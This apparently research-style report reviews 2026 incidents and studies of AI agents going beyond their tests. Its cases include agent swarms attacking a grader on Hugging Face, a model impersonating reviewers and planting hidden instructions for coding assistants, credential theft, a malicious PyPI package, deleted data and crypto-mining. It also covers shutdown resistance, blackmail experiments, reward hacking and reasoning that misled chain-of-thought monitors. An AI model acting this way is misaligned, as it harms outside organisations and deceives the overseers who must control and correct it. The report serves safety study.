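Many of the volunteers were close to the end of their budgets or believed they had been poisoned. The main coordinator appointed recruiters to find such agents. In one experiment, the other agents told the volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". On 9 July, an agent called 53927 agreed to try to make its own system reset. It never reported back, and its transcript ends right after the experiment. The other agents warned one another not to repeat the experiment.

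Some agents had to be persuaded. One promised to break its target, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent told it that it was poisoned anyway and that the information would save hundreds of others. The first agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but that fairness to the others mattered more. It decided to keep its promise, though Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did. Another agent still had a very large budget but agreed to end its run early after the others pressed it, reasoning "Our own utility maybe already near zero" and "Sacrifice rational."

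In the pass/fail model, an agent with no chance of passing loses nothing by sacrificing itself. This helps to explain why poisoned agents were easier to recruit, but not why they helped at all. An agent's score does not rise when another agent succeeds, and the results of some experiments arrived only after the volunteer's run had ended. An agent with episodic myopia that aimed only to raise its own score would have had no reason to take part. One volunteer noted that it would not see the results after it exited, and called its actions altruistic.

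The agents rarely traded favours explicitly, and the investigators did not notice any of them leaving the shared work to others to concentrate on their own tasks. One possible explanation is that OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate, and the agents treated requests from the board like requests from an official partner. The agents may also have seen themselves as one group, since nearly all were copies of the same model. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

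The agents also made these sacrifices because they mistakenly believed there was a second check. A poisoned agent could still have passed by submitting its flag, so any poisoned agent that ended its run without doing so gave up a pass.

### How far the case applies to other agents

OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack, and had trained it to be unusually persistent. It had also run the models without the safeguards that block dangerous cybersecurity work in its public products, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often a customer's agent would do something similar.

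Some of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, rather than on the research model. One of them repeated the attack and ran code on another Hugging Face server. Others copied or read data from private datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol agents were a small share of those in the attack, but this does not show that the model was less likely to join, because the investigators did not report how many such agents OpenAI had launched.

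In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), outside researchers recreated parts of the incident. They gave agents an impossible task, a note saying that the solutions were on Hugging Face, and a message board with ready-made ways to reach the internet. The agents very often hacked systems outside the task, sometimes in ways the researchers had not meant to make possible. GLM 5.2, an open model from another developer, stole an access token and tried to download the solution with it. The agents rarely raised ethical concerns while working, but when the researchers asked them afterwards, they recognised that they had cheated and that it was wrong. Because the note told the agents where the solutions were, the experiment can't show whether OpenAI's agents were looking for solutions or for information about the grader.

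In another study, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), agents began to coordinate on a shared message board even though the researchers had only listed it in a configuration file. But none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so none of them passed a key to another agent there. In OpenAI's case, agent 38148c found working credentials and posted them immediately, and hundreds of other agents were there to use what followed.

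## Other agents that acted on people and systems outside their tests

OpenAI's agents had to get past the controls that isolated them from the internet before they could attack Hugging Face. In most of the other incidents that companies and testers disclosed in the summer of 2026, the agents used a connection that was already open, so some of the organisations involved blamed the test set-up more than the models.

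### The AI Security Institute's incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation that began on 25 July 2026 and compared two simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had to break into three connected environments to retrieve a flag, and their instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work and gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It did not tell them what else they could do online.

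In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 out-of-scope actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so counting runs is more informative than counting actions. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) contained an out-of-scope action, as did one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%) and none of the 44 runs of the other five models. These rates are rough because some agents used accounts that earlier ones had left for them, so the runs were not independent.

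The agent behind most of the actions was looking for a way into one of the simulated systems. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, it came across a real software developer whose email domain also appeared in its test environment. The match was a coincidence, but the agent concluded that it could reach its target by getting malicious code into the developer's open-source projects. It submitted a change to one of them, myNetwork, that looked like an ordinary fix.

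The agent needed someone to approve the change, so it tried to influence the people who could. It researched the project's maintainers and emailed two developers under invented names, with malicious downloads in some of the messages. It created a second GitHub account to pose as an independent reviewer who supported the change. It also left hidden instructions to trick AI coding assistants into running its code.

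Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malicious code and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent denied the charge, altered the code and used its second account to vouch for itself. According to a summary of its reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent timed the second account's comment so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". Demir told Reuters that the replies from the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion until he tested the code in isolation.

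The maintainer closed the request. AISI has found no real-world harm, although the agent briefly gained access to an isolated environment where a suspicious user was testing its code. AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. AISI was not monitoring the runs live. On 28 July, a general security alert about data leaving one of its machines led staff to the agent, and they stopped all the runs within an hour.

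In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent also tried to work with other agents on the same test. It published its own GitHub login details for them to use and later left instructions for coordinating, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. The token was useful to GPT-5.6 Sol whoever had left it, so this is not evidence that the two models cooperated. GPT-5.6 Sol also exposed a server containing attack code to the internet in a failed attempt to get into the range.

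### What the agent may have believed

AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to the agent's persistence with a hard task. In some runs, agents on the harder range received the instructions for the easier one by mistake, which led them to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The pass/fail model predicts more cheating when a task looks impossible. But in some other runs, agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed.

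AISI is uncertain whether the main agent knew that it was deceiving real people. iTnews reports that the agent wrote at one point that it was more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", yet it still seems to have taken the two developers for part of the exercise. The agent took care to look like two different people, but this does not show that it knew the developers were real, because a simulated reviewer could also have noticed clumsy coordination.

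### Incidents in tests built by Irregular

After OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs. It found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three took place in tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for cybersecurity risks. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and that it had to find a flag. They did not limit where Claude could look, and a mistake in the set-up had left the internet connection open.

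In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target but found a real company with the same name. In all four, it eventually recognised that the company was real but continued the attack. It stole credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later said that the model had also deleted records.

In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company's systems to install it. It first noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and at one point it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number so that it could register an address. The package was online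 for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

In the third incident, an unreleased research model could not reach its simulated target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as unrelated to the exercise.

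In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first review had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task, failed, and then broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no further incidents of similar severity.

Other customers of Irregular had similar incidents. OpenAI reported that one of its models had exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target, and found and used credentials for operating the site. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that an error by Irregular had given one of its models internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in another organisation's service. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity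 Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it changed the other company's internal systems. The US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to question its containment and monitoring.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the later disclosures to the same problem that Anthropic reported first. The later disclosures are therefore weak evidence about how often test environments leak, but they show that models from three developers attacked real systems when a test environment leaked.

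### Kimi K3 and Claude Mythos Preview

In August, the research firm Frontier Security reported a milder case involving Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot lets anyone download. The Next Web (2026) reports that the test environment's internet connection was open by mistake, and that the model used it to reach GitHub and cheat but did not hack anyone. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*.

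eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* covers a dispute over who was responsible. AISI, which publishes the testing software Inspect, called Frontier's claims inaccurate and said that users have to configure the software themselves. Frontier said that it had not enabled internet access on purpose.

Claude Mythos Preview's escape in April 2026 was different because Anthropic had put the model in a restricted environment and told it to try to get out. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that the model found a way to reach the internet, messaged the researcher in charge and published details of what it had done. The escape is therefore evidence of the model's ability, but not of a tendency to leave its sandbox unprompted. Publishing the details, however, went beyond the instruction.

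| Agent and test | Goal | Internet access | What it did | Who was affected | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, AISI | Find a flag in simulated networks | Open by design | Used fake identities to promote malicious code | Two developers, a student and GitHub | The student and the maintainer, then a security alert |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI | Same | Open by design | Opened outside accounts and put attack code online | Outside service providers | The attack failed, and AISI ended the runs |
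| Opus 4.7, Irregular | Find a flag | Open by mistake | Stole and deleted data | A company with the fictional target's name | Nothing at the time |
| Mythos 5, Irregular | Find a flag | Open by mistake | Published a malicious package and used stolen credentials | 15 systems, including a security company's | PyPI removed the package automatically |
| Anthropic's research model, Irregular | Find a flag | Open by mistake | Broke into an application | An unrelated company | The model itself |
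| Early Opus 4.6, Irregular | Find a flag | Open by mistake | Broke into outside systems | Other organisations | Nothing at the time |
| OpenAI model, Irregular | Find hidden information | Open by mistake | Exploited a website and used its credentials | The website's owner | Irregular later paused the tests |
| Muse Spark 1.1, Irregular | Find a flag | Open by mistake | Broke in and changed internal systems | Another company | Irregular later disabled the test |
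| Kimi K3, Frontier Security | Pass a cybersecurity test | Open by mistake | Used GitHub to cheat | Nobody outside the test | Nothing before it cheated |
| Mythos Preview, Anthropic | Escape from a sandbox | Blocked | Escaped and published the details | Nobody, as far as is known | The researcher learned of it from an email |

### Whether these were configuration errors

In July, Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its instructions had told Claude there was no internet access, so Claude could reasonably take what it found for a simulation. Irregular said the website that shared the fictional target's name was so poorly secured that most leading models could easily exploit it. It also said incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and concluded that the case showed nothing notable about any particular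 model. Willison found the attacks in AISI's test unsurprising, given the open internet access and missing filters.

The agents reached real systems through an open connection, and closing it would have prevented the incidents in Irregular's tests. The false statement "You do not have internet access" also made matters worse, because an agent that noticed the connection would have to decide what else was false. The instruction "You should not access the internet" would still have applied with the connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions for the model and to check that every task has a solution.

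But internet access does not explain why an agent uses it to attack someone. Agents had internet access in all 122 of AISI's runs and stayed within scope in 112 of them. In Irregular's test, the instructions gave the internal addresses of the agents' target, so the agents that attacked the public website had looked beyond those addresses.

Anthropic's first review found such incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Many of the other agents may have had a fair chance of finding the flag by the permitted route, or no working internet connection, so the low rate doesn't show that the models were reluctant to cause harm. A better test is how often a model attacks outsiders when the permitted route fails and another is open. Anthropic recreated that situation in a simulation, using a task whose only solution was out of scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of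 the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet.

Anthropic also tested whether the models had made an honest mistake. It restarted the original runs from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw individual results from the run without the rest of the transcript. Mythos 5 was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

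These results are strong evidence against the view that Mythos 5 was simply misinformed. In the pass/fail model, believing that the victims are fictional removes the penalty c for harming them. If an agent leans towards that belief whenever it helps with the task, its reluctance to harm people will restrain it only when the evidence leaves no doubt that they are real. Anthropic also tried out new monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but these monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated.

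The other two models in Anthropic's July report behaved differently. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, so clearer instructions might have prevented much of the harm it did. The research model had stopped on its own in the original run, which Anthropic took in July as a hopeful sign that newer models respond better. But the model continued the attack in most of the reruns.

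By September, Anthropic had withdrawn its earlier judgement. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the faulty set-up. It also says it relied too much on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. It still found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

Training may account for part of the recklessness. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems, while the same model before the training, and several public Claude models, did nothing as severe. The result supports the earlier account of training on faulty tasks, and it suggests that a model with this tendency does not need an open connection to reach outside systems.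 It does not establish what caused the actual incidents. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which did not become more common during reinforcement learning.

### METR's count of incidents

Agents also seem to misbehave in ordinary work, so faulty tests are probably not the whole explanation. METR looked at agents' behavior more broadly in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against the user's intention.

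| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR believes that most of the 24 cases from published sources happened during real use. It left out tests that try to provoke misbehaviour, but 18 cases came from its own capability tests, which are not ordinary work either.

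METR graded each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and for deception. Twenty-five cases involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But the list includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so an agent that successfully hid its actions would be missing from it.

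The count doesn't measure how often agents misbehave or which developer's agents are worst. METR chose its 18 cases as the most interesting from a quick review of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Thirteen of the 44 cases come from Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, which may reflect how much Anthropic published. A copy of Claude Opus 4.7 did the finer grading of severity, and seven of the cases involved that model.

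METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. But it judged that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though not to keep the group running if people made a determined effort to shut it down.

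## Acquiring computing power, access and time to run

A group of agents running without permission, like the one METR considered plausible, would need computers, logins and time to run before anyone stopped it. Resource acquisition means gaining more of these than a task needs or allows. It can also mean gaining money or the help of other agents.

Suppose the date-sorting agent finds a folder of 40 logins and takes one to open the grader's files. It is using a resource for one step of its task. If it also copies the other 39 and saves them for later, it is stockpiling. The classic argument about power is that agents will gather resources that are useful for almost any goal, so it predicts only the stockpiling. The agent's goal of passing this test is enough to explain why it took the first login.

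In the pass/fail model, a bounded goal gives an agent only a weak reason to stockpile. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent will later need a spare login, and that having one would then raise its chance of passing by 0.30. Spares therefore raise its overall chance of passing by 0.015, so an agent with c = 0.10 would not break a rule to get them. But an agent that has already decided to steal one login may count the whole theft as a single breach, so that taking the other 39 adds no further penalty. Spare logins are worthless to the agent once it has passed, so the strongest evidence of open-ended stockpiling would be an agent that keeps or adds to its resources after its task is over.

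How much an agent values future reward matters here too, as it does in the theorems by Turner and colleagues. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that short-sighted agents might gather power that brings benefits soon, while far-sighted agents might gather power that lasts. Both would have reason to seek a password that works immediately.

### The ROME agent

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how a software agent called ROME acquired resources its tasks did not need. The team trained ROME in its Agentic Learning Ecosystem, a collection of tools for building agents. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital money by running calculations.

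The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several runs, and they coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent had started these actions itself. It had connected to an outside machine in a way that can bypass a firewall's checks on incoming traffic, and it had used some of the processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Its prompts contained no instructions to do either, and neither was needed for its tasks.

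Axios brought the case into the news in March 2026 with *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. The agent's motive is unknown. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of reinforcement learning, but its account of the incident does not quote the agent's reasoning or identify a goal that the money would have served. It also does not say whether the agent earned any money or what scores the episodes received.

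Mining cryptocurrency does not help repair a program, so it looks more like stockpiling than password theft does. This also makes it hard to see why the reward would have reinforced mining. The agent may have been gathering money for later use, or it may have been repeating a pattern from its training data, since people who break into servers often mine cryptocurrency on them. The firewall alerts and logs are good evidence of what the agent did, but they fit both explanations.

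### Resisting shutdown to finish a task

An agent can gain time by stopping people from switching it off. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, began publishing experiments on this in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the main one. Thirteen models had to solve maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that the next fetch would run a script that shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

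OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When Palisade told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when Palisade also told it to shut down even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt gave the shutdown priority over every other instruction.

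Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the models faced conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When they told three models that the shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, the resistance disappeared. It did not return when they added that a newer system would replace the model. In a small replication published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 with DeepMind's, although zero in 100 is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

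The conflict does not fully excuse the models. Palisade's prompt in the replication asked o4-mini to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". A model that disables a shutdown script because it gives the maths priority is still taking an instrumental action. Palisade's researchers attribute the resistance largely to a drive to finish the task, and do not claim that the models have a general drive to survive.

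A control experiment by the DeepMind team supports that reading. The team sent the shutdown instruction only after each model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. We would expect this from an agent with a bounded goal once it has passed.

Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments fit this pattern less well. In the best-known version, Claude 4 threatened to reveal a fictional supervisor's affair unless the supervisor cancelled its shutdown. Most of the models tested still used blackmail when they had no assigned goal and faced only the threat of replacement. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

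Thorstad adds that Palisade studied a single task in which resisting did no significant harm, and that with clearer instructions, resistance remained mainly in one of the thirteen models. These are good reasons not to infer that future agents would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. They matter less for the narrower question of whether an agent will take extra time to finish a small job, as several models did.

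### Newer models and requests they can verify

Agents have a legitimate reason to ignore some shutdown requests, because an attacker could plant one in a file. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) distinguished this caution from resistance to shutdown by letting models check a digital signature that proved the request came from their operator. They inserted a shutdown request at various points in recordings of agents at work and observed how seven models responded.

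Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The rate was 1.4% on recorded sessions of real developers' work. In a smaller test, the models had no way to check a request. In another, the researchers planted unauthorised requests in files and query results, and the correct response was to ignore them and carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

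| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

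When Claude Fable 5 couldn't verify requests, it ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones, probably out of caution about who was asking rather than resistance. It also ignored 31 of the 32 planted requests, and it always complied on these tasks when it could verify the request. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine request, but an attacker could usually stop it.

Some models kept working even after verifying a shutdown request. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the signature, or just under 1% of all requests. In one test, Kimi K3 postponed a verified shutdown request because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". In almost a fifth of the failures in developers' sessions, however, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing, so not all of the failures were resistance.

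Biyani and colleagues blocked the models' commands, so they measured whether a model tries to carry on after a request to stop, while Palisade measured whether it gets around the shutdown mechanism. Because these measures differ, the lower rates do not show that newer models have improved. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send a request would also get a perfect score.

### Direct tests of resource-seeking

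InstrumentalEval, a benchmark from 2025, has 76 written scenarios in six categories, such as hacking computers, evading shutdown and making copies of itself. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental convergence. The answers are only text, so the benchmark measures what a model writes, not what it would do with real tools. Some scenarios also prompt the model towards the behaviour they test for. One has the model explain how it would handle climate sceptics at a conference, including any steps that people might not immediately notice. No category covers gathering money or computing power.

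Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran the benchmark on 16 versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different stages of training. The share of answers showing such behaviour was 25% before preference training and reinforcement learning, reached 46% early in reinforcement learning and fell to 12% by the end. A larger model from the same family also scored lower after reinforcement learning than before. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily makes models seek power, at least when it rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check.

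The rise in the middle is less certain. At the peak, the first judging model flagged 46% of answers, and a second agreed with it on only 55%. Random labels would have agreed with the first judge on between 46% and 54%. The two judges agreed on 88% of answers from the final version, but a judge that flagged nothing would have agreed with the first just as often.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven models control of a simulated computer and ten administration tasks to do on it in a row. They defined the minimum access each task needed. For example, a model asked to create a user who can only read log files exceeds that minimum if it also gives itself full control of the machine without a password.

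A judging model flagged power-seeking in 51 of the 2,800 tasks, and people confirmed it in 40, or 1.4% of all tasks. After correction for the judge's errors, the rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of Gemini's rate came from starting the next queued task before anyone had assigned it, which Azarm and colleagues attribute to hallucination. Resource acquisition was less common than unauthorised changes to the machine.

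Power-seeking was much more common on tasks where the model struggled. It occurred in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. This is consistent with agents seeking extra means when the permitted ones fail. Threatening to shut down any model that passed fewer than 70% of its tests did not raise the overall rate. Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the threat by trying to gain time to run through more of its assigned work. It went back to repair tasks it had failed and openly explained why.

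The evidence for these low rates has several weaknesses. People reviewed only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had cleared, and the researchers assumed the rest were harmless too. They also tuned the judge to ignore unnecessary administrator rights where using them is standard practice. When they told a model outright to seek power, the judge flagged every run, but this shows only that it can recognise obvious cases. The models were older than those in the incidents of summer 2026.

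Other tests, which looked at the tools agents choose, found excess more often. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that most of eleven models sometimes picked a tool with more access than they needed, and did so much more often after a tool had failed. *FORTIS* (2026) found that models treated a missing optional feature as permission to use a more powerful tool that offered it. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) measures how readily agents take instrumental actions more generally. Choosing an overpowered tool exposes more of a system than the task requires, but it does not show that the agent wants to keep the extra access.

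### How much of this is stockpiling

ROME is the only one of these agents known to have pursued a general-purpose resource with no apparent use in its task, and why it did so is unknown. In most of the other evidence, agents sought resources for a particular purpose. OpenAI's agents gained credentials and administrator access in July 2026 that went far beyond anything their tasks allowed, but they did so mainly to learn about a grader. There is therefore much more evidence that agents with bounded tasks take what seems useful for the job than that they accumulate resources without limit.

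However, most of these tests would miss stockpiling because they end when the task does. *SysAdmin* gives an agent ten consecutive tasks and lets it carry access from one to the next, but only within a single session. Resources can outlast the agent that acquired them, as happened with the shared accounts in AISI's July evaluation, although the agents sharing those accounts were all working on the same test. A more informative experiment would leave spare logins and computers within an agent's reach after it had passed the test, and record whether it gave them up, kept them or looked for more.

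## Conditions that make agents go further or stop

The same agent can follow the rules on one task and break into a server on the next. In the pass/fail model, whether it cheats depends mainly on how much cheating would raise its chance of passing. Several teams have tested how this and other conditions affect agents' behavior.

### Tasks with no honest solution

After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed its models' attempts at ExploitGym and found no correct answers for 198 of the 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

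Some of this gap may be due to time. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, while one that is stuck keeps running and has longer to find the board. Also, whether a task was solved does not show whether it was possible. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's designers estimate 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, which would be at least 269. If that is right, models must have reached some correct answers by routes the designers did not intend.

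A benchmark can avoid this uncertainty by making every task impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes ordinary programming tasks and changes the tests to contradict the written description. In one version, a single expected answer is wrong, as in the faulty date-sorting test. In the other, the tests require two different answers to the same question. The researchers told the models to follow the description and to stop if the tests conflicted with it, so any pass meant the model had cheated.

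On tasks adapted from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one test expected a wrong answer and 54% of the time when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems where one test expected a wrong answer, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. Impossible tasks therefore do not always lead to cheating, as Vaid also found with agents working alone.

Models cheated more on *ImpossibleBench* tasks whose original versions were easy, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding about hard tasks. But none of the benchmark's tasks can be passed honestly, so difficulty can affect only the chance that a cheat succeeds. An agent may need to understand much of a complicated program even to fake a repair. The benchmark also counts only successful cheats, so it leaves out failed attempts to cheat on hard tasks.

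### Longer runs and repeated failure

OpenAI varied how much reasoning its ExploitGym agents could do, in some cases allowing far more than its public products do. Agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to take part in the message board. OpenAI also found that the agents rarely gave up and often turned to methods further outside the rules as they went on.

More time gives an agent more opportunities to break rules, even if it is no more willing to break them. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of finding the board each hour and always joins when it does. It has about a 10% chance of joining within 10 hours and a 63% chance within 100. OpenAI's result therefore does not show that longer reasoning makes an agent more willing to break rules, but a developer who allows longer runs should expect more cases either way.

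Agents may also cheat more after they fail. When Zhong and colleagues let models submit several times and told them which tests had failed, the average cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%. The pass rate on the original tasks also rose, from 80% to 83%. The extra submissions gave the models more chances to cheat, so failure may not be what caused the increase in cheating.

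In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect of failure on the internal activity of three open models. They used everyday stories, none about cheating, to find a pattern of activity that tracks how badly a task is going. This pattern grew stronger as failures accumulated, including over the turns before a model cheated on a coding task.

Moderately weakening the signal in a Qwen model made the model cheat less, which suggests that the signal contributes to cheating there. Weakening it further made the model misread failing tests as passing. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the signal distinguished runs with cheating from honest successes but not from honest failures, so there it may only reflect that the task is going badly.

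### When the shortcut is necessary

*Instrumental Choices* compares several conditions on the same tasks. Each of its seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut.

| Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|
| Get a financial ledger through an audit | Move funds into a restricted reserve |
| Keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall | Take credits from another team |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use someone else's account with higher limits |
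| Continue a software rollout during maintenance | Override the maintenance controls |
| Save a training run before a cost limit ends it | Disable the cost or shutdown controls |
| Finish analyses before a machine is retired | Interfere with the machine's shutdown |
| Answer support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Keep hidden notes for future sessions |

The researchers tested ten models: two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four from Chinese developers. Each model attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in total. A program checked the machine's final state to see whether the model had taken the shortcut, and the researchers corrected two of its results by hand. Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%.

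The table shows how many of the 210 runs in each condition involved the shortcut. The paper gives the first and last counts directly, and the others follow from the differences it reports and the total of 86.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 (1.9%) |
| Same, with monitoring | 6 (2.9%) |
| Same, but with a vague policy on the shortcut | 14 (6.7%) |
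| Same as the first, with critical stakes | 4 (1.9%) |
| Same as the first, with critical stakes in existential terms | 3 (1.4%) |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 (8.1%) |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 (0.5%) |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 (17.6%) |

Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while raising the stakes had no effect. The pass/fail model may explain the difference. When the official procedure worked, the models completed 98.9% of the tasks, so the shortcut could add almost nothing to their chance of success, and making success more valuable gave them little extra reason to take it. No condition combined high stakes with a blocked procedure, so the benchmark did not test whether stakes matter when an agent is stuck.

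The two conditions that permitted the shortcut show that models took it mainly because it helped. The overall rate of 5.1% includes the 18 runs from these conditions, which broke no rule, so it does not measure only out-of-scope action. In the four conditions with a clear ban and a working procedure, the rate was 2.0%.

The cases were also concentrated in a few models and tasks. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 73. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut. But in *BAITBENCH*, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest reward hacking rate of the seven agents tested, at 76%, so an agent that takes no shortcuts on one benchmark can still reward hack often on another.

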